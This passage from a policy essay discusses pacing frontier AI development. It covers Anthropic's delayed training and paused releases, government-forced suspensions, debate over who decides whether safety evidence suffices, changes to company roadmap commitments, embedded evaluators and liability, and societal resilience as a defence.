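A company that waits to release a model risks losing its lead. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A legally required wait of 90 days for every new generation could use up much of that lead unless China accepted something similar. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on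 the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

Governments have already shown that they can delay or suspend a model. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Both interventions were based on concern about the models' capabilities, and neither required anyone to explain how the models worked inside.

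### Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?

Waiting periods and thresholds give a lot of power to whoever applies them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A leading company has less to lose from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions.

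Amodei would give government the final say, which makes his plan stricter than OpenAI's on this point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

Anthropic's commitments illustrate why enforcement matters. Its roadmap included a dated alignment goal that covered systematic audits and a check of the training data against the company's constitution for Claude. Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October 2026. The company reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It said it was still considering which goals would work best.

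Anthropic's current roadmap has dated goals for security, preventing misuse and monitoring the company's own AI development, but none for understanding models. It also has two dated policy goals. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish either a proposal on pacing AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

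GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals once its models can automate research to a certain degree. That commitment is only as firm as the goals, which the company can rewrite. There may be good reasons to rewrite them, and few companies publish enough for anyone to notice such a change, but outsiders could do nothing about it.

Embedded evaluators would help, because they could see whether a company does what it says. Liability could help too. Amodei argues that a company should remain responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that courts should keep this role but doubts that liability alone would be enough. Liability would leave judges to decide, probably after something has gone wrong,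 whether reasonable care includes examining a model's internals.

### Preparing for models to fail

A rule that developers must understand a model before releasing it would affect only the developers who follow it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, not only alignment. They think societal resilience is the most neglected of these and should become central. In their view, slowing AI down can provide useful time, but not if protecting existing institutions becomes an end in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

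The main advantage of resilience is that it does not require anyone to understand the model. A hospital that can work for a day without its software is better protected against failures, whether they are caused by a language model, a burst pipe or a criminal. Fixing security flaws faster protects a company from its competitors' AI agents as well as its own.

But it moves much of the cost from developers to everyone else. A water company would have to maintain manual controls and train staff to use them, although it had no say in when the model came out. This preparation also takes years. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the people who run power grids and water systems need some of the time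 that a slower release would give them.
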